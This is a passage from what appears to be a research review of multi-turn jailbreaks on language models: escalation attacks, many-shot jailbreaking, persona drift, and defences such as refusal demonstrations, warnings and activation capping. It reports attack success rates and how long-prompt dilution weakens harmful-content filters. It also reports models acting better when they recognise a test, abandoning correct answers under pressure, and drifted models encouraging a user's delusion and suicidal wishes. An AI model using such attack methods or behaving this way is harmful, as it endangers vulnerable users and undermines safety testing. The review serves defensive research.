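The average starts at 43% mostly because three models, the two Vicunas and Mistral, hardly resisted. Without them, the averages are 10%, 59%, 70% and 84%, a much steeper increase. None of the models tested is recent, and those three were never strong on safety, so the increase in attack success is more informative than the absolute rates.

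Because these rates are not cumulative, they can fall from one round to the next. Qwen2's rate dropped from 100% to 72% between the second and third rounds, and ChatGLM's from 98% to 90%. The drops may reflect recovery, but the third round was also more severe than the second, so the models might have refused those questions in a fresh conversation too.

Qwen2's fourth-round result also counts against recovery. Its rate was back at 100%, although the severity had risen again. If the four rates follow the same conversations, every conversation that had stopped being harmful in round three was harmful again in round four.

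The same data provide a better test. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared seven schedules for increasing severity. Six of them included two consecutive rounds at the same level, so a fall in attack success between those rounds could not be due to higher severity. On average across the seven models, success rose by between 4 and 15 points in four of the six schedules and fell by one point in the other two. Another turn at the same level was, if anything, more likely to produce harmful output, and there is no sign that models generally corrected themselves.

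The averages hide one exception. In one of the six cases, Qwen2's rate fell from 90% to 18% while the severity stayed the same, then to 10% when the severity rose. This pattern resembles recovery more than any other in the data. However, the two questions at the same severity level were different, and a severity label only roughly measures how likely a model is to refuse.

The single-model figures are also noisy. All seven schedules begin with the same increase, so a model's first-round rate should be roughly the same in each, but Mistral's ranged from 38% to 80%. One of ChatGLM's figures cannot be right as printed. If 98% of its second-round replies scored at least 4 out of 5, the average score for that round would be at least 3.94, but the review gives 3.22. A fall of a few points in one model's curve therefore means very little, and even Qwen2's drop to 72% calls for caution.

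### When the first failure comes

Survival analysis, a method long used in medicine, separates repetition from real deterioration by calculating the hazard, which is the chance that the first failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If h(t) is the hazard at turn t, the chance of getting through t turns without any failure is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard (the chance that an attack succeeds at a given turn, given that it has failed so far) is flat, the cumulative success rate rises only because the attacker gets more attempts. A rising hazard means that later turns are riskier than earlier ones.

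*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied this method to nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model answered correctly. The user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for instance by appealing to an expert, claiming that everyone disagreed or being rude. The study recorded when the model first gave up its correct answer, which happened in 88 of the 140 conversations held back for testing.

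One study compared the effects of sudden and gradual changes in the user's messages. It converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the distance between consecutive messages. Large jumps went with a much higher hazard, or risk of immediate failure. For GPT-4o, each unit of distance multiplied the estimated hazard by about 4.7.

Accumulated change, the sum of all the jumps so far, seemed to have the opposite effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman estimate that it multiplied the time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. They call it protective and suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually. It would be surprising if this were also true of harmful requests, because escalation attacks depend on gradual change.

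A high drift total may be a result of surviving rather than a cause of it, because a longer conversation has more jumps to add up. A model that has already withstood several challenges may also have been asked a question it knows well. Li, Krishnan and Padman checked their finding with a second kind of statistical model, but it too used drift totals that may depend on how long a conversation lasted, so the check is inconclusive.

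Another result in the paper seems to contradict this by suggesting that accumulated change is harmful. The paper describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 rounds before failure, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. However, the accompanying table suggests that the groups may be based on each statistical model's overall prediction of risk. If so, the results don't conflict, but the text describes the groups incorrectly.

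Either way, the finding is weak evidence about escalation attacks. Abandoning a correct answer under pressure is a different failure from producing harmful instructions, and the user in these conversations was not working towards a goal. Big jumps between messages were mostly switches from one kind of pressure to another, such as from politeness to rudeness. In an escalation attack, each small step brings the conversation closer to a harmful request.

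Survival analysis would suit escalation attacks well. Li, Krishnan and Padman used their results to build a simple monitor that raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, usually two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. They tested it only on finished conversations, so they could not tell whether an alarm would have helped. A standard survival analysis also stops at the first failure, so it can show how long a model resists, but studying recovery would require restarting the timing after each lapse.

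### Single messages and whole conversations in system cards

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year and a half old, but Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested a newer one, Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a separate experiment with a limit of seven turns. The attack succeeded on 27% to 47% of requests, depending on how it was set up, compared with 77% to 98% for DeepSeek-V3.

Developers test their models in long conversations before release and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) is useful because it gives results for both single messages and whole conversations on the same subjects. Experts at the company wrote descriptions of a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played that user in the conversations. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

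The differences are largest for suicide and self-harm. The rates below are for the models alone and for the models with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. (A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the model reads before the conversation begins.)

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, claude.ai prompt |
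|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | not on claude.ai |

The two columns can't be compared directly because they measure different things. For single messages, Anthropic counts the share of replies that are harmless, and by this measure the problem looks nearly solved. For conversations, it uses a subject-specific rubric to judge whether the model behaved appropriately, which is a higher standard, and by this measure the models mishandle a quarter to almost half of conversations. In Anthropic's child safety tests, most failures in conversations without a system prompt were replies that fell short of ideal rather than actively harmful ones. The figures therefore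 don't show that a longer conversation raised Sonnet 5's rate of harmful replies from 1.2% to 37%.

Part of the drop also comes from repetition. If, for illustration, each conversation had ten turns and Sonnet 5 had a 1.2% chance of a bad reply at each turn, about 89% of conversations would contain none. For that figure to fall to 63%, the chance per turn would have to be about 4.5%. Repetition could therefore account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from the stricter rubric, harder situations or the effect of the conversation itself, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

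The rubrics also differ between subjects, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across subjects. On child safety, Sonnet 5 passed 88% of conversations without a system prompt and 96% with the claude.ai one. It does not necessarily handle child safety better than self-harm, because the self-harm rubric may be stricter. Comparisons between models on the same subject are more reliable, but the margins of error are wide. The difference between Sonnet 5's 63% on self-harm and Sonnet 4.6's 74% is not statistically significant.

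The comparison with and without the system prompt is the cleanest in the table because the model and the test are the same. Anthropic says it leaves the prompt out of some tests to see a model's underlying tendencies more clearly. Adding the prompt raised the pass rate on self-harm by 27 points for Sonnet 5 and 38 points for Fable 5. At least in these tests, a standing instruction at the top of the context can greatly help a model keep responding safely.

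The claude.ai system prompt does not always help. On child safety, Sonnet 4.6 passed 92% of conversations without the prompt and only 85% with it. The prompt can also make a model too cautious. Across all subjects, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of acceptable single messages without the prompt and 1.54% with it. People who use Sonnet 5 through another company's product may get neither effect, since that company writes its own system prompt.

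Anthropic ran these tests without the other safeguards it uses in production, so claude.ai users may be better protected than the figures suggest. However, Sonnet 5 mentioned much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Anthropic found that this had only a modest effect on its behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may do somewhat better than it would with a real user.

Results for Anthropic's other recent models are similar. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that the models had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai prompt had largely fixed this. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes its behaviour over several turns as in line with Opus 4.8's.

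In September, the card for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, yet did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Performance on single messages can evidently change without a matching change in conversations, so a developer cannot use one to predict the other. (Anthropic has since replaced these models at the top of its range with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November.)

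The pass rates don't measure recovery, because one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation. Anthropic's description of the transcripts is more informative. In cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 4.6 often helped step by step until a request was clearly harmful, while Sonnet 5 was more likely to ask early on what the work was for. In a surveillance test, Sonnet 5 built a system for classifying people but refused to apply it to real social media posts. In both cases the model stopped the escalation before the most harmful step.

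Sonnet 5 did less well when the warning sign came early in the conversation and the risky question came late. In some of the self-harm tests, the user mentioned a distressing event, such as losing a job, and later, without mentioning the distress again, asked about something that could reveal a suicide method. Sonnet 5 recognised the risky context about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but acted on it less consistently in later turns and more often gave details relevant to a method.

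## How attack success grows with the number of bad examples

An escalation attack relies partly on the model's own replies to move it toward harmful answers, whereas in a many-shot attack the attacker writes those replies. The attacker usually sends them all in one prompt, with the real question at the end, so the model has no earlier turn in which it could have refused. It can still refuse at the start of its reply or stop partway through, but the context contains no good replies of its own to return to.

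### Why examples change the reply

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, attribute the attack to in-context learning, the same ability that lets a model translate an English word after reading a list of other English words with their French translations. Unlike the ranked replies discussed earlier, the examples in a many-shot attack have no scores and only show an assistant complying every time.

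Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence about who is speaking. A model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and safety training makes the well-behaved assistant by far the likeliest. Each invented reply is a little evidence for a different character. If p is the probability that the next reply fits that character, their formula for N examples is

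log [ p / (1 − p) ] = b + γ × N^(1 − d)

The left side is the log odds of the bad character. The starting value b is strongly negative for a character that training has suppressed, γ is the weight of the evidence, and d, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which further examples lose their value. If b is −6, γ is 1 and d is 0.5, then p is about 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. The behaviour hardly changes at first, then switches over a fairly narrow range.

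Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 128 examples. The main tests measured whether the model would make statements typical of, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-back measurements. However, those measurements differed from the rest in how strongly the researchers had altered the model's internal activity, so they didn't test whether the formula can predict results for long prompts from results for short ones. Agreeing with a nasty statement is also a much smaller lapse than writing out dangerous instructions.

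### The power law

The main measurements come from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), which tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now long out of date. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, all five gave the harmful answer almost every time after roughly 128 examples. Claude 2.0 also learned to insult users who asked innocent questions, doing so about half the time after 8 examples and over 90% of the time after 256.

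Requests for harmful material took more examples. For Claude 2.0, the attack success rates were:

| Invented examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

An escalation attack usually has about eight compliant replies in its context, and eight had almost no effect here. Automated Crescendo, an escalation attack, succeeded in more than half of its conversations with GPT-4. The models and requests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that escalation depends on more than the number of compliant replies. The replies in an escalation attack also lead towards the specific thing the attacker wants.

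Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after reading them, and E is the average over many questions and prompts. The left side is the loss, which is high when the harmful reply is unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the level of the loss, the exponent α sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate, and K is the loss that would remain after an unlimited number of examples. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C setting its height and α its steepness.

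In an invented case with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the loss is 10 divided by the square root of n. The probability of the reply is e raised to minus the loss. The last two columns show the same case with C doubled to 20:

| Examples | Loss, C = 10 | Probability | Loss, C = 20 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% | 2.5 | 8% |
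| 256 | 0.625 | 54% | 1.25 | 29% |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 73% | 0.625 | 54% |

Reading the loss as a probability works well enough for a one-word answer. For a long reply, the loss applies to one exact text, and in Anil and colleagues' graphs it reaches the hundreds. The probability of that exact text is then practically zero, even when the model often writes something just as harmful in other words. The law therefore describes how the attack strengthens but doesn't directly give its success rate.

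The same kind of curve appeared when the researchers gave a model examples of ordinary tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions. This suggests that many-shot attacks use the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. If so, a developer can't simply remove that mechanism. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to have higher exponents, so they learned faster from both good and bad examples.

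### Why fine-tuning delayed the attack

Doubling C in the invented case leaves the exponent at 0.5, but the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach any given probability. In general, doubling C multiplies the number needed by 2^(1/α), so with an exponent of 0.25 the attacker would need 16 times as many.

Safety training on Claude 2.0 raised C and left the exponent largely unchanged. This held for both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. In tests with up to 30 examples, a harmful reply was again less likely at the start, but each further example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

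A large enough delay might protect a model that can read only a short context. Anil and colleagues doubted that this protection would last, since context limits had recently grown from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. An attacker may also find another way to lower C.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks in which the final reply broke the pattern by refusing or answering politely. On the longest attacks they tested, 96% to 100% of the trained model's replies were appropriate, compared with 3% to 79% for the original model. On three of their four test sets, extra examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. The trained model also refused fewer acceptable requests than the original and could still learn a new task from examples.

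Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and those of Anil and colleagues to their training data, in which half of the many-shot attacks used unfamiliar speaker labels to disguise the invented dialogue. The lengths of the attacks may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as the longest they tested, which had 48 examples. Their results show that training can flatten the curve over the range it covers, but not that the protection extends to longer attacks. On the fourth test set, the curve still sloped toward greater attack success, and they extrapolate that the trained model would begin to fail there at about 256 examples.

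Ackerman and Panickssery also tried removing the markers that show where each speaker's words begin, so that the invented replies no longer looked like the model's own. Without any training, this protected the model almost completely against three sets of harmful questions. It did much less to stop insults, with only 27% to 46% of replies judged appropriate. They suspect that their small model sometimes failed to understand the unfamiliar format, so a stronger model might benefit less. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the format shifted C but not the exponent.

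### Refusals as counter-examples

If compliant replies are evidence that the assistant is badly behaved, refusals should be evidence that it isn't. On the simplest reading of Bigelow and colleagues' account, the effect depends on the difference between their numbers, so 20 refusals would cancel about 20 compliant replies.

Anil and colleagues placed 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, before an attack with 205 harmful examples, and attack success fell from 61% to 54%. This is roughly what we would expect if success depended on the number of harmful examples and refusals in the prompt. Averaged over the four categories in the table above, success rose from 46% at 128 examples to 59% at 205, or about 0.17 points per example. A seven-point fall is therefore equivalent to removing about 40 harmful examples, or two per refusal, though with 256 test questions the true effect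 could easily be smaller. A defence that works this way also needs more refusals as the number of harmful examples grows, which Anil and colleagues considered impractical.

Adding a warning worked far better, cutting attack success from 61% to 2% against the same 205 examples. The warning, placed before and after the user's prompt, cautioned the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. Its effect on ordinary requests was left for later work. Since the warning is an instruction, the refusals it produces don't count as spontaneous recovery.

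The difference may have a lot to do with position. The 20 refusals all came before the attack, while part of the warning came right at the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested position directly by adding a single harmful question and its refusal at different points in the context. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success was:

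| Position of the refusal | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| At the start | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| In the middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the user's final question | 4.2% | 0.0% |

(The paper gives the 63.5% once for 32 harmful examples and once for 64, so the exact length of the attack is unclear.)

One refusal at the start helped about as little as Anil and colleagues' 20 refusals had, but the same refusal at the end, just before the model's reply, almost stopped the attack. With the refusal there, the share of acceptable requests refused rose by at most 1.6 percentage points on both sets of requests and both models tested.

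Neither simple counting nor the simplest version of the researchers' theory can explain this. The theory treats each harmful example as a small step of fine-tuning that happens inside the context. In two small models, as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the internal representation of a fixed harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. If that account is right, the model may stop treating the question as harmful, which would make self-correction unlikely. But the researchers' approximation adds up the steps without a term for order, so it predicts that a refusal should help equally wherever it appears.

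Refusals worked best when the developer's software inserted them after the user's last question. A model recovering on its own can't put a refusal there, because its earlier refusals all come before that question. None of the three positions tested by Chen, Zhang and colleagues was just before the last question, where a model's most recent refusal would normally be. The repeated-request test in the previous section is closer to that case. Earlier refusals stayed in the conversation, and asking again raised attack success by only 2 to 6 points. However, none of those conversations began with a long run of harmful replies.

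The effect of a refusal example also depends on the request it refuses. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested other kinds of jailbreak on three small models. A fixed set of general refusals lowered one attack's average success rate from 53.4% to 40.6%, but made one of the models slightly more vulnerable. Four examples of refusing requests that used the same attack as the user's lowered the average to below 10%. Developers can collect such examples only after someone has identified the attack.

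Example refusals can also interfere with other safety measures. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that they made safety instructions up to 21.2% less effective when the instructions set the model a task, but up to 4.3% more effective when the instructions gave it a role to play.

Good examples may also affect a safety-trained model less than bad ones. Anil and colleagues found that, after enough fine-tuning on harmless replies, adding more harmless examples to the context no longer made a harmless reply more likely, but adding more harmful examples still made a harmful reply more likely. They tested the two kinds separately, so this doesn't show what happens when good examples follow bad ones. Still, the finding suggests that a few good replies may not offset an equal number of bad ones.

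### Reasoning models and longer contexts

Models that reason before replying may detect the pattern before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. In arithmetic problems, the examples pushed the model towards a wrong answer. At any given attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The prompt included an instruction to disregard the section containing the examples, so the model was following an explicit rule as well as correcting itself.

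For harmful requests, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original set but up to 25% of the time on a reworded set, and longer reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since it was often hard to tell whether a reply broke the rules. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models but made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning.

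Ordinary many-shot attacks have become much less effective on stronger models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without an added defence, and that adding the refusal at the end cut this to 4–5%. With 256 examples, the undefended rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Success still rose with the number of examples, but from a much lower starting point than on the small open models.

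*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that plain question-and-answer examples never succeeded against GPT-5.4, though examples in another form still worked. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with fixed templates, one of which used a few examples. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. The most successful attacks, in which another model kept revising its request based on the replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. Franco's templates did not use hundreds of examples, so their low success rates don't rule out that a longer attack would work.

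A long prompt can also weaken the separate filters that developers use to catch harmful text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless text and tested 15 filter configurations. On average, the filters caught 76% of the passages when the text was about 250 words long and 25% when it was about 32,000. Most of the loss came from dilution. When the researchers filled the text with copies of the harmful passage instead, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. A many-shot prompt is closer to the second case because it contains harmful material throughout, so filters are probably more likely to catch it than a single harmful request in a long, harmless document.

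## How the assistant persona drifts and what restores it

A language model can play many characters, and training makes it most likely to play a helpful, honest one called the assistant persona. If the model refuses requests partly because it is playing this character, it may refuse less when it drifts into another, even if nobody has argued with its refusals.

A many-shot attack changes the assistant persona by including assistant turns that the attacker wrote in advance. In an ordinary long conversation, the subject and the user's manner can change the persona, even if the user doesn't intend this.

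### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the persona in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for each token. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different system prompts per role. A judge model picked out the replies in which the model had really taken on the role. Averaging the activations over those replies gave one long list of numbers, or vector, for each role. The researchers also averaged the activations from replies in which the model had no role to play. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

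v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

A reply's position on the axis is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far the activations h point in the direction v. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its usual one, and a low value means it resembles the state during role-play.

Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked that this one was meaningful. A separate analysis of how the roles differ from each other found nearly the same main dimension in all three models, and that dimension lined up fairly well with the axis. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to give themselves human names and invented pasts. When the researchers pushed two base models, which had no assistant training, towards the assistant end, those models described themselves more often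 as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. The assistant persona therefore seems to be built partly from helpful human characters that models learn before assistant training.

### Drift that nobody intends

To see how the persona moves during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end throughout the coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same for all three tested models and all three models that played the users.

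The difference seems to come from what users ask for. Defined tasks, technical questions, editing requests and how-to questions kept the model near the assistant end, and coding conversations consist almost entirely of these. Emotional disclosures, pressing the model about its inner workings, and asking it to write in a particular personal voice moved it away.

The user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, much of the drift comes from changes in the user's messages, and the model could return to the assistant persona as soon as the subject changed.

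That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The simulated users were responding to the model, so a model that had already drifted would tend to prompt messages that kept it there. Testing the effect of history requires keeping the last message fixed and changing the earlier ones. Russinovich and colleagues did this with Llama 2 and a request about a swear word, and a single earlier turn made a large difference.

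Drift also occurs when users have a practical purpose and no evident wish to change the assistant's character. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), which examines care assistants for older adults, reports 214 episodes of drift in 160 of 449 sessions. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. The worst case was sessions on physical wellness, where drift rose from 3% to 38% of replies.

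Judging by the same counts, most episodes were probably brief. They covered 455 replies in total, or about two each. At least 54 episodes began after the assistant had drifted and returned earlier in the same session. Those returns could be spontaneous recoveries, but a structured session also moves on to its next topic, which might bring the assistant back without any self-correction. The drift departed from the assistant's expected conduct but was not necessarily harmful.

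Persona drift is associated with more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues gave models a role, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the persona axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

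Those roles were assigned, however. The evidence of harm from drift that develops by itself comes from a few case studies with simulated users. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama became a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. These conversations show that natural drift can end very badly, but they are too few to estimate how often it does.

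### Deliberate pressure and the way back

A persona-based jailbreak tells the model to become a character who would help with the harmful request. This can move the model far from its assistant persona in one message. Across the three models Lu and colleagues tested, such prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, versus 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the same kinds of question directly. These rates don't measure the risk from a long emotional conversation, where nobody has told the model to behave badly.

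The study's best example of a return to the assistant persona comes from one of these jailbreaks, in which Qwen played a broker of inside information and moved far from the assistant end. Questions about the character's background pushed it further away, while requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought its activations back to the normal range. It then refused a harmful question in about half of the repeated runs, after answering the earlier harmful questions every time.

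This looks like spontaneous recovery, but the harmful question it refused was a new one, on a different subject, and the model might have refused it more often at any point. The refusals also occurred in only half of the runs, although the activations had returned to normal. An attacker would have little reason to ask the ordinary questions that brought the model back, so the result is more encouraging for people who drift into trouble by accident. (Tests on real conversations that have gone wrong come later.)

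### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the model near the assistant end by force. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations at a given layer whenever their position on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the position is above the threshold, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the threshold is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5, assuming v has length 1. The rest of the activation doesn't change. The researchers set the threshold at about the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

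On 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. This was the best of many settings the researchers tried, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit. A model that gave harmful replies to 65% of the prompts without capping would still give them to about 26% with it.

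When the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped models no longer encouraged the delusion or the isolation, and they recognised the suicidal user's distress. Because the researchers changed the model's position directly, this is better evidence that losing the persona contributes to harm than the correlation is. The software makes the correction at every token, so the result is not evidence that models correct themselves. Only someone with access to the model's internal computations can apply the cap.

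The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the search for the axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. Similarity to the English axis (1 means the same direction) ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state fell below the threshold set for English, so an English cap would alter normal replies. Yoo and colleagues did not test how this would affect the quality of those replies.

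Steering a model towards the assistant end of the axis can reduce harm outside English. When a jailbreak assigned it a harmful character, Qwen gave clear help with 51.1% of harmful requests across nine languages, and steering reduced this to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the result by at most about two percentage points. The direction seems to transfer across languages better than the threshold does.

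### Does drift keep growing?

People often assume that a model drifts further with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift can instead settle at a level. They write the drift at the next turn as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here D is the difference between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. The term g is the systematic change, which can depend on how far the model has already drifted. The term η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder or other correction.

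If g = 2 − 0.5D, with no noise and no reminders, a model that starts at zero drifts to 2, then 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4, where the push away from the reference and the pull back towards it cancel out. A single reminder that reduces drift by 1 would at that point lower it to 3, after which it would climb back towards 4. The same reminder at every turn would hold it at 2.

A model resting at 4 has stopped getting worse, but it has not recovered. To recover, it would have to move back towards zero without help, and nothing in this example makes it do so. The equation is therefore somewhat reassuring about very long conversations, but it doesn't imply that the model will ever correct its behaviour.

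Dongre and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. In one, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules on length, tone and format while the user increasingly asked for changes that broke those rules. In the other, models played customers who had to pursue a set goal while shopping or booking flights. Over eight to ten turns, the models' divergence from GPT-4.1 mostly fluctuated within a band and did not keep growing.

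They estimated the level by fitting a straight line, change = a + bD, which gives a resting point at −a/b. If we call that point D*, the gap from it at the next turn is, on average,

D(t+1) − D* = (1 + b) × (D(t) − D*)

With b at −0.5, as in the example, half of the gap remains after each turn. The fitted values for the rewriting task were:

| Model | b, no reminders | Level, no reminders | b, reminders | Level, reminders |
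|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues take the negative slopes as evidence of a force that pulls the model back. But we would also see a slope of −1 if each turn's divergence were a fresh random draw around a fixed average, because a lower value would usually follow a high one by chance. Three of the six slopes are almost exactly −1, so they give little evidence of any pull. The slope of −2.44 is stranger, because it implies that each turn's gap from the resting point is 1.44 times the size of the previous one and on the opposite side, so the model would swing ever more widely and never settle.

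GPT-4.1, the reference model, read the same conversation as the tested model, along with the original goal. If the conversation made both models drift in the same way, the difference between them could stay flat. Comparing the tested model against a fresh conversation, the standard used here, would reveal that drift.

The evidence shows only that drift need not grow without limit, at least over ten turns of ordinary tasks. This finding does not easily extend to conversations with a user who has a harmful aim. In Salmani and Lewis's long adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies was still falling near the end.

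Reminders helped somewhat. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's alignment scores from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Dongre and colleagues say the resting level fell consistently, but their table shows it rose for the larger LLaMA model on the rewriting task.

### Drift in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied much longer conversations. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, with 28 to 2,484 user messages each. At various points they copied the context, asked the model a personal question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. This let them measure drift repeatedly without influencing the rest of the session.

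A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the model disclaimed personal preferences in the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the average score after the real session. On one session of 1,242 user messages, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the gap well.

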